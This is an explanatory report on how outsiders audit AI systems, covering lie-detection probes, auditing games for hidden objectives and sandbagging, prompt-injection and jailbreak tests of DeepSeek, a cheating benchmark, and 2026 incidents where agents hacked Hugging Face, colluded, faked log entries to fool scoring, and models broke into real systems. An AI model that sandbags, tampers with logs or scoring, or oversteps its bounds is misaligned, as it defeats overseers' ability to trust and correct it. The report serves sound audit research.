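Goyal and colleagues' second task was to catch a developer giving false answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each honest answer, they made a false one by reporting the model's response to a different input. A lender could do the same when its model rejects an application, by reporting the model's approval of a similar applicant instead. The probe had to decide whether a reported answer was the model's actual response to the given input.

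When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. An auditor who does not already know the model cannot tell a false "yes" from an honest one. This matches the formal argument about operators who recognise an auditor and send it to a better-behaved model.

Deeper access improved detection. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, the model's confidence score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the application that the model really processed. But the average with full access was only about 0.7, too low for reliable detection.

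The difficulty of detection also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the original. Without this precaution, the confidence score alone detected the cheating almost perfectly. But their simulated developer lied about the answer while handing over genuine internal values for the substitute input. A real developer might falsify those too, though it is harder to make several layers of false activations consistent with one another than to change a "no" to a "yes".

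### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. When instructed to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

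The table gives the average AUROC across the four models and all 64 runs, using the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Giving the auditor one hidden layer helped more than increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000. The audit scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and that layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts without it. The deeper layers added little. A developer worried about revealing its whole model could therefore share one layer and still give the auditor most of the benefit.

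However, the results differed between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, the reply text alone gave 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. For Mistral's model, more transcripts could also make up for the missing layer. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The experiment probably understates what an outsider could do. The probe received the reply as a compressed count of its words and could not look up facts. The lies in this dataset were false answers to questions that the model normally answered correctly, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could probably have caught nearly all of them from the text. Access to hidden layers would matter more for lies that outsiders cannot check, such as a false account of why an agent made a payment.

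The probes did badly on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something, chose a wrong answer when a user mentioned a harmful purpose, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-answer test, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than guessing. On average, more training data made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. The probes may have learned to detect traces of an instruction to deceive, which other lies do not necessarily leave.

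A lie-detection probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of lies and flags 5 percent of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. In a million replies, it would catch 950 lies and flag 49,950 honest replies, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

In all three of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, the auditor knew what it was looking for. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to discover it. In an influential game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it.

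*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access, meaning it could send the model queries through an ordinary software connection. This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, and a developer could offer one without the other.

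In a harder game, auditors did badly even with access to the models' internals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models and asked which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two were sandbagging, and two of the other three had odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that made them look suspicious.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine activations. They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and named one that was as the only model fit for release. The activations contained useful evidence against that model, but the auditors didn't trust their probes enough to rely on it.

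The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. They judged two of the five correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half. But training on a single correct example brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made the results hard to interpret. The auditors also ran out of time before they could train one of the models. Taylor and colleagues think that with more training runs, the auditors would probably have judged two more models correctly.

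Fine-tuning therefore helped these auditors more than reading activations did, although full activations rank as deeper access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. A developer could allow white-box inspection but withhold fine-tuning, or allow both but give auditors too little time to use them. With only one team of auditors, though, the game cannot show how often either method would work.

AuditBench replaced human teams with an AI investigator so that Sheshadri and colleagues could repeat the audit many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator had 10 guesses per run. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many different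 passages, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools. On the models most thoroughly trained not to confess, these tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that often failed to use its tools well, so a stronger investigator might benefit more from white-box access.

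The winning tool also needs more access than "black-box" suggests. It relies on plain continuations, which customers can't request from the many commercial services that accept messages only in the chat format. An outsider who needs the operator's permission to request them is closer to the 35.5 percent result than to the 58.0 percent one.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave AI auditors different background material, including a library of code, before they tested coding agents, and found that this material could affect what the auditors elicited from the agents. A developer could therefore improve an audit by sharing a few documents, without revealing the model's internals.

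### When a model explains itself

White-box tools ought to help most when a model gives no honest account of its behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small language models. Each model used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some were trained to explain it falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

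| Auditor's method | Truthful explanations | No trained explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Examples and the best white-box tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

When the models' explanations of their behavior were truthful, questioning the models worked slightly better than examining their internals. Otherwise, the best white-box tool, which traced how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points over the examples alone. The gain was about 10 points when the auditor had only three examples, and it shrank as the number of examples grew. Most of the other white-box tools made little difference.

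Zhong and colleagues also prove that, for an auditor who makes the best possible use of the evidence, no white-box tool can raise accuracy by more than √(I/2). I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool reveals about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the question, the earlier answers and the explanation. If I is zero, the tool cannot help. If it is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points. Access to the weights may therefore add little for an auditor who already has thousands of informative answers but a lot for one who has only evasive answers.

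Outside audits seem to work best on models that readily reveal their behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases. The more readily a model mentioned its bias, the more often black-box audits found it, with a correlation of 0.79. Good results on such models may therefore give false confidence about a model that conceals its behaviour.

Researchers planted all these hidden behaviours, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary with how the behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such narrow training may leave clear traces in a model's internals, which would make planted faults easier to find than natural ones.

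### What an auditor loses when access is refused

In the invoice example, the effect of C's refusal depends on what D, the monitoring firm, wants to know. If D wants to know how often C's agent pays the wrong supplier, it can run many test invoices through the company's account, and C can reasonably say that D doesn't need the weights for this. If D suspects that C treats test invoices differently from real ones, running more of them won't show whether it does. D needs evidence from inside the system or from payments that C didn't know were being checked.

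An outsider might find hidden behaviour by asking the right question, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the agent was safe. Taylor and colleagues' game suggests that granting access would not be enough to determine whether it was safe either, particularly if the auditor had only a week.

Goyal and colleagues argue that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This gives the two sides more to negotiate over. If C won't show its model's internals, D could ask for more queries, a separate copy to test, or permission to fine-tune that copy on C's servers. Computing power is the only one of the three resources that D can buy without C's consent, and it did little to help detect manipulation or lies. C still controls the number of queries, so even an audit that needs only many answers depends on C's willingness to supply them.

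## Audits carried out without permission, and counts of who allows them

An auditor who needs only a model's weights or its answers can sometimes work without asking the developer. Outsiders have audited AI systems using weights that anyone can download, accounts that anyone can buy, and records that users handed over. Other researchers have tried to count how many developers open their systems to auditors, but these counts are hard to interpret because they are based mostly on what companies publish.

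### Testing downloaded weights

The US government has tested Chinese models this way. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

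The widest gaps were in security. CAISI exposed agents in a simulated environment to malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (a way to get around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

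CAISI is not neutral, since a White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. Outsiders can't rerun its private benchmarks. But anyone who doubts the jailbreaking result can download the same weights and try a similar test, and DeepSeek can't alter those copies or block the tester.

A tester who sets up someone else's model badly can make it look worse than it is. NIST guarded against this when testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, by running the model on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on a science benchmark. The evaluation covered five areas and nine benchmarks, according to Digital Today, and put the model about eight months behind the leading American models.

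CAISI combines the benchmarks using a method from exam marking, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as it would for students and exam questions. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, which gives it about 3.2 times the odds (10^(200/400)). On a task that Kimi K2.5 solved half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 76 percent of the time.

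Free access to the weights does not guarantee a thorough audit. In its preliminary evaluation of a later model, Kimi K3, NIST's CAISI based the cybersecurity score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. It scored other models on more tasks and more kinds of skill, so the estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain, even though nobody had refused CAISI anything.

The weights are also only part of the product. DeepSeek's app may add filters and hidden instructions, and DeepSeek keeps the app's logs. The 94 percent figure is for the model as CAISI ran it, and a company that hosts the same model behind good filters might do much better. An auditor would have to test that company's service to find out.

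### Testing through purchased access

Outsiders mostly have to test closed models using what the developer sells. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, which holds reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself and keeps the test items private so they do not end up in training data.

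*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring software or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

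| Model or group | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could be due to one scenario. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. That is narrow enough to separate it from Grok 4.7, but closely ranked models could easily change places if Gray Swan used other scenarios.

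These tests require only the access that developers sell, because Gray Swan supplies the task and watches what the agent does. Gray Swan may still have had more access than an ordinary customer. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings they can cite when they release a model. Gray Swan therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies it ranks.

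Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An Nvidia model came last in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions even though the two companies are working together on 12 more benchmarks, which offers some reassurance about Gray Swan's independence. Attackers who made 15 different attempts on that model had a 94.3 percent chance of getting through. If the attempts were independent and equally strong, each would have worked about 17 percent of the time, so a tester who tried only once would probably have thought the model safe.

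An outsider can also repeat a test to detect changes that a developer has not announced. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a set of 542 biology prompts, some dangerous enough that a model should refuse them and others harmless. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the refusal score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dangerous prompts rose from 46 to 74 percent between runs. In the earlier run the model itself declined requests, but in the later run a filter blocked nearly all the requests that failed. SecureBio concluded that Google had probably added a filter or tightened an existing one.

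Claude Opus 5.5's score for answering harmless prompts rose from 37.3 percent on 29 October 2026 to 56.7 percent a week later, while it still refused almost all the dangerous ones. Days later, Anthropic said publicly that it had been reducing false alarms from its safety filters. Grok 4.7's score for refusing dangerous prompts fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent over roughly the same month.

SecureBio also has a relationship with at least one of these companies, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of Anthropic's evaluators. But any customer can use the method. In the invoice example, D, the monitoring firm, could have the company send the same few hundred test invoices to vendor C's agent every week. A sudden change in the results would suggest that C had altered something, but wouldn't show what it had altered.

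### Checking which model is answering

Customers may not notice when a hosting company swaps in a smaller or compressed model to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such swaps as a statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the hosting company and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same source.

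Their preferred test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It compares the average similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are answers from the hosting company, and k measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where their text matches. If the two sources behave identically, the result is zero apart from chance variation.

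Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, yes and no, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The reference copy says yes 90 percent of the time, and the hosting company's model says yes 50 percent of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two company answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a company answer with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

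With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against the altered models that Gao and colleagues tried, meaning it typically detected the change about three times in four. They then tested 31 services that were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Some companies may have compressed the model on purpose, and others may just have set it up differently.

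A company can make substitution harder to detect by swapping models for only some requests. If the company in the yes-or-no example did this for half its requests, 70 percent of its answers would be yes, and the discrepancy would fall from 0.32 to 0.08. Swapping a share s of requests multiplies the discrepancy by s², so the tester needs roughly 1/s² times as many answers. Detecting a company that swaps one request in ten takes about 100 times as many answers as detecting one that always swaps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text performed poorly against this tactic and against lightly compressed models.

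Changes to a model are much easier to detect where a service reveals token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) asked a model for one token at a time and tracked the average probability of each possible token. They could detect a change as small as one step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But this method shows only that a model has changed since the last test, and many commercial services don't provide the probabilities.

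Closed models are also difficult to audit because outsiders have no reference copy to compare them with. When auditing a reseller, they can use the official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. In close tests of three services, almost half the identity checks failed. Outsiders cannot check the official service itself this way because they have no reference for it.

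### Records from users and customers

Users can also volunteer their own records to auditors, either by installing a browser extension that copies what appears on the screen or by downloading their account history and sending it in. The auditors remove personal details, including other people's, and look for patterns. They don't need access to the developer's servers because the users already have the data.

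The Mozilla Foundation studied YouTube's recommendations with an extension that more than 37,000 volunteers installed. In 2021 it published an analysis of 3,362 videos that the volunteers regretted watching, 71 percent of which YouTube had recommended. Researchers who study chatbots have begun to collect conversations in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analyses more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.

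These records show what happened to real users, which artificial tests cannot. They are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because people choose whether to take part. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, so their study can show what a harmful conversation looks like but not how many users have one.

A public body that uses a system can also supply records, sometimes because the law requires it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public-records request to get the scores that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had given to thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show how an audit can end in a dispute over standards. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending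 for both groups. Although the two sides agreed on much of the data, they disagreed about which kind of fairness mattered.

For a tool like C's, the customers hold the most useful records. D would need 15 months of one company's payments to have a good chance of catching a one-in-10,000 error. If 15 customers of the same size shared their requests, C's payment instructions and their own notes of what went wrong, D would have enough data in a month. The customers would have to agree on a common format and check their confidentiality terms, but they would not need C's logs.

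### What outsiders still miss

Gray Swan could see an agent delete another team's file because Gray Swan had built the file store. D cannot see what happens inside C's servers, and C does not have to show D the agent's reasoning. An uninvited audit works best in an environment that the auditor owns, but real harm rarely happens in such environments.

Auditors without permission cannot test models that are not yet on sale. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. The breach of Hugging Face in July, for example, arose much earlier in development than the final version that evaluators usually see, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Even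 a perfect test of the released model would therefore have come too late.

Safeguards inside a company may also differ from those customers meet. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often left safeguards off for internal use. SecureBio can use prompts to test the filters on a public service, but not to find out whether the company's own engineers have to go through them. Apollo adds that some risks depend on company procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every copy of a model in use and what staff do after an alarm.

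Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it has been preparing to work inside developers as an embedded evaluator. Still, the Hugging Face case supports the argument. Outsiders learned of the breach because Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclosed it, and no test of a public product would have revealed it.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

Someone who tests a service without permission risks losing their account and being sued, and may still worry about computer-misuse law despite some helpful rulings. Since 2022, American prosecutors have had instructions not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice counts as security research.

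Copyright law adds another uncertainty because it restricts breaking technical locks on protected works. Researchers asked for an exemption to test whether AI models are trustworthy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because the problems the researchers described came from companies' control over their own services, not from the ban on breaking locks. An exemption would not have helped a researcher whose account the company had closed.

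Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. It has two parts:

- A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find.
- A technical safe harbour protects those researchers' accounts. An independent body, such as a university, could approve them in advance, or the developer could give reasons for a suspension and hear an appeal.

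More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Criminals would gain little by calling themselves researchers, since the proposal protects only people who report flaws responsibly and avoid harm. The account rules are more difficult, because a developer that sees someone asking repeatedly about nerve agents has to decide quickly whether to block them. Approving researchers in advance would help, though it would favour people at well-known institutions.

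*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to handle flaws after someone finds them: a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports on to every affected company. A trick that fools C's agent may work because of the model C rents from E, and may also work on other companies' models. E and its other customers might never hear of the flaw if D reported it only to C.

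OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer responding to the proposal. After seeing an early draft in 2024, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of some safety flaws, such as attacks that hijack an agent, but not for ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic's new verification programme for cybersecurity researchers is narrower still, because it gives permission only to people Anthropic has approved.

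HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue over it, and to relax terms of use that would interfere with it. The promise covers only systems the organisation controls. If C adopted the wording and E did not, D could safely test C's software but might still break E's rules whenever a test reached E's model.

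Researchers who rely on users' records face similar risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had used a browser extension to collect the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, even though the volunteers had agreed to take part. A safe harbour that covered only research on jailbreaking and security flaws would not have protected those researchers.

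### What the counts measure

Counting refusals would require a list of access requests and the reply to each. The best-known counts measure other things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers disclose about 30 agents, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they publish. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) tracks how companies responded to evaluators' findings. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) looks for the bias audits that New York City requires employers to post when they use certain hiring tools.

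| Count | What it covered | Main result | What silence could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | 30 agents, to the end of 2025 | No public information on third-party testing for 23 | No test, a confidential test or a refusal |
| Transparency Index | 13 companies, 2025 | Average score of about 40 out of 100 | The public was not told; auditors may have been |
| Belfer Center | 179 findings of significant risk | No specific, public company response to 154 | No fix, or a fix that the company did not announce or credit |
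| New York City study | 391 employers | 18 posted audits | No tool, a tool outside the law or a violation |

Staufer and colleagues distinguish missing information from evidence of absence. Their index has 45 entries for each agent, and where they found no public information, they said so instead of recording a "no". They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. They invited developers to correct the entries, and fewer than a quarter replied. A developer that did not reply may have been hiding something or may just have been busy, but either way it had not refused an audit.

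The Transparency Index is an even poorer measure of access. A developer could score well by publishing detailed documents while turning away every auditor, or score badly despite giving an auditor its weights under a confidentiality agreement. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues also changed the questions and added companies, so the fall does not measure how much companies' conduct changed.

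The Belfer Center's study examines what happens after an audit. It collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. It classed 211 of these as credible safety hazards under the developers' own published standards, and 179 of those met stricter criteria for significant risk. The study counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific fix and attributed it to the finding. Policymakers did little better than companies, taking up 40 of the 211 findings, only one in a binding way.

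Under the attribution rule, if an evaluator had reported Gemini's low refusal score and Google had then tightened its filters without saying so, the Belfer Center would have counted that as no response. The figure of 154 therefore means that the public could rarely tell whether an evaluation had changed anything, not that 154 hazards remain. The study can also make developers who refuse access look better than they should, since evaluators who see less of a system tend to find less to report.

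Interviews give more direct evidence about who refuses access. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with New York City's law and found that auditors had enormous difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors of hiring tools. The sample is small, and people with a complaint may be more willing to talk. Auditors had this difficulty even though the law required an audit. The duty falls on the employer, while the vendor may hold much of the data, an arrangement that would be familiar to D.

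The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring or promotion, but it gives employers a good deal of discretion to decide whether their own tools do that. Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits and for the notices that employers must give applicants. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. They called the result "null compliance" because outsiders could not tell whether an employer that posted nothing was breaking the law or had no duty to post.

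Enforcement has not resolved this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. The agency depended mainly on complaints, and a rejected applicant who never got a notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

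## Cases from 2026 in which developers set the terms of access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. The developers still set most of the terms, so these cases show that a company can welcome auditors while withholding much of what they need.

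### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI had no legal duty to admit outside researchers, since even California's reporting rule did not cover the breach. On 29 July it reached an agreement with METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice in August.

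The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed the day before for such investigations. The six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

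METR had also proposed asking whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left these questions out, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. It also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been communicating without permission since May and compromised more of its systems after 13 July.

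The agreement therefore excluded some of the most useful questions. Jackson and Ford (2026) recount in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI teams came across related activity in late May and again on 27 June, and that an outage triggered a security response on 5 July. Anyone trying to prevent another breach would want to know why OpenAI did not stop the agents then, but the investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

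The investigators also could not query the main model behind the attack, an internal prototype that produced about 90 percent of the transcripts in the fullest set they received. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a good safety reason for refusing access, but it left the investigators with less evidence. They could read what the model had done, but they could not rerun it with different instructions to see how its behavior changed.

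### Checking for missing records

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and then about 200 more. It had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also handed over the agents' messages to one another, more than 70,000 messages and files in all.

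The investigators used both kinds of record to test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, but found only three. This small sample is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

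The investigators had already written two drafts based on this partial set when OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which they judged to cover the vast majority of the agents involved. According to Jackson and Ford, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during this last visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public account would have been noticeably different and would have included a warning about missing data.

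An auditor who gets only one kind of record cannot run this check. If OpenAI had supplied the transcripts without the messages, the investigators would have had nothing to compare them with. In the invoice example, vendor C could in good faith give D, the monitoring firm, only some of its logs, and both might fail to notice what was missing.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained entries that the agents had faked, though the investigators found such entries only in small experiments. An operator can therefore hand over its logs honestly and still mislead an auditor if the AI system can tamper with them. A hash chain would not have detected the fakes, because the entries were already false when the software recorded them.

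The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that they would have had difficulty telling whether the model was misleading them. Over six days, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of the model, which few auditors could afford. It also switched off filters that got in the way of the analysis and raised the rate limit tenfold.

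### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a broad description of its scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the places METR marked.

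METR also wrote that two concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redacting the report. It said that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. METR stands by its findings, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

Even so, the investigation established facts that no outsider could have. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Press accounts had commonly described the attack as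 an attempt to cheat by finding the test's answers. Hugging Face could not have determined the motive from its own records, which showed only what the intruders did.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. OpenAI wrote that the outside investigation informed its analysis and that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report or check its claims before publication. Forlini points out that it omits the specific prompt OpenAI gave the agents. The independent researchers had answered seven questions about 18 days, but a casual reader could easily assume that they had verified OpenAI's whole account.

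### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

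Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. It found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This part of the assessment is fairly credible, because Anthropic could have blamed the misconfiguration alone and companies seldom have a motive to exaggerate the faults of their own products.

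Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This finding is harder to accept on the company's word, because it depends on whether Anthropic searched all the relevant records and whether the search worked. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts covered less than a third of the activity, and outsiders noticed the gap. When a company assesses itself, nobody independent checks for such gaps.

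When a company assesses itself, its staff can start at once and can usually question the model, which METR could not do at OpenAI. But the company also chooses which incidents to cover. Anthropic's four cases do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

### From pledges to contracts

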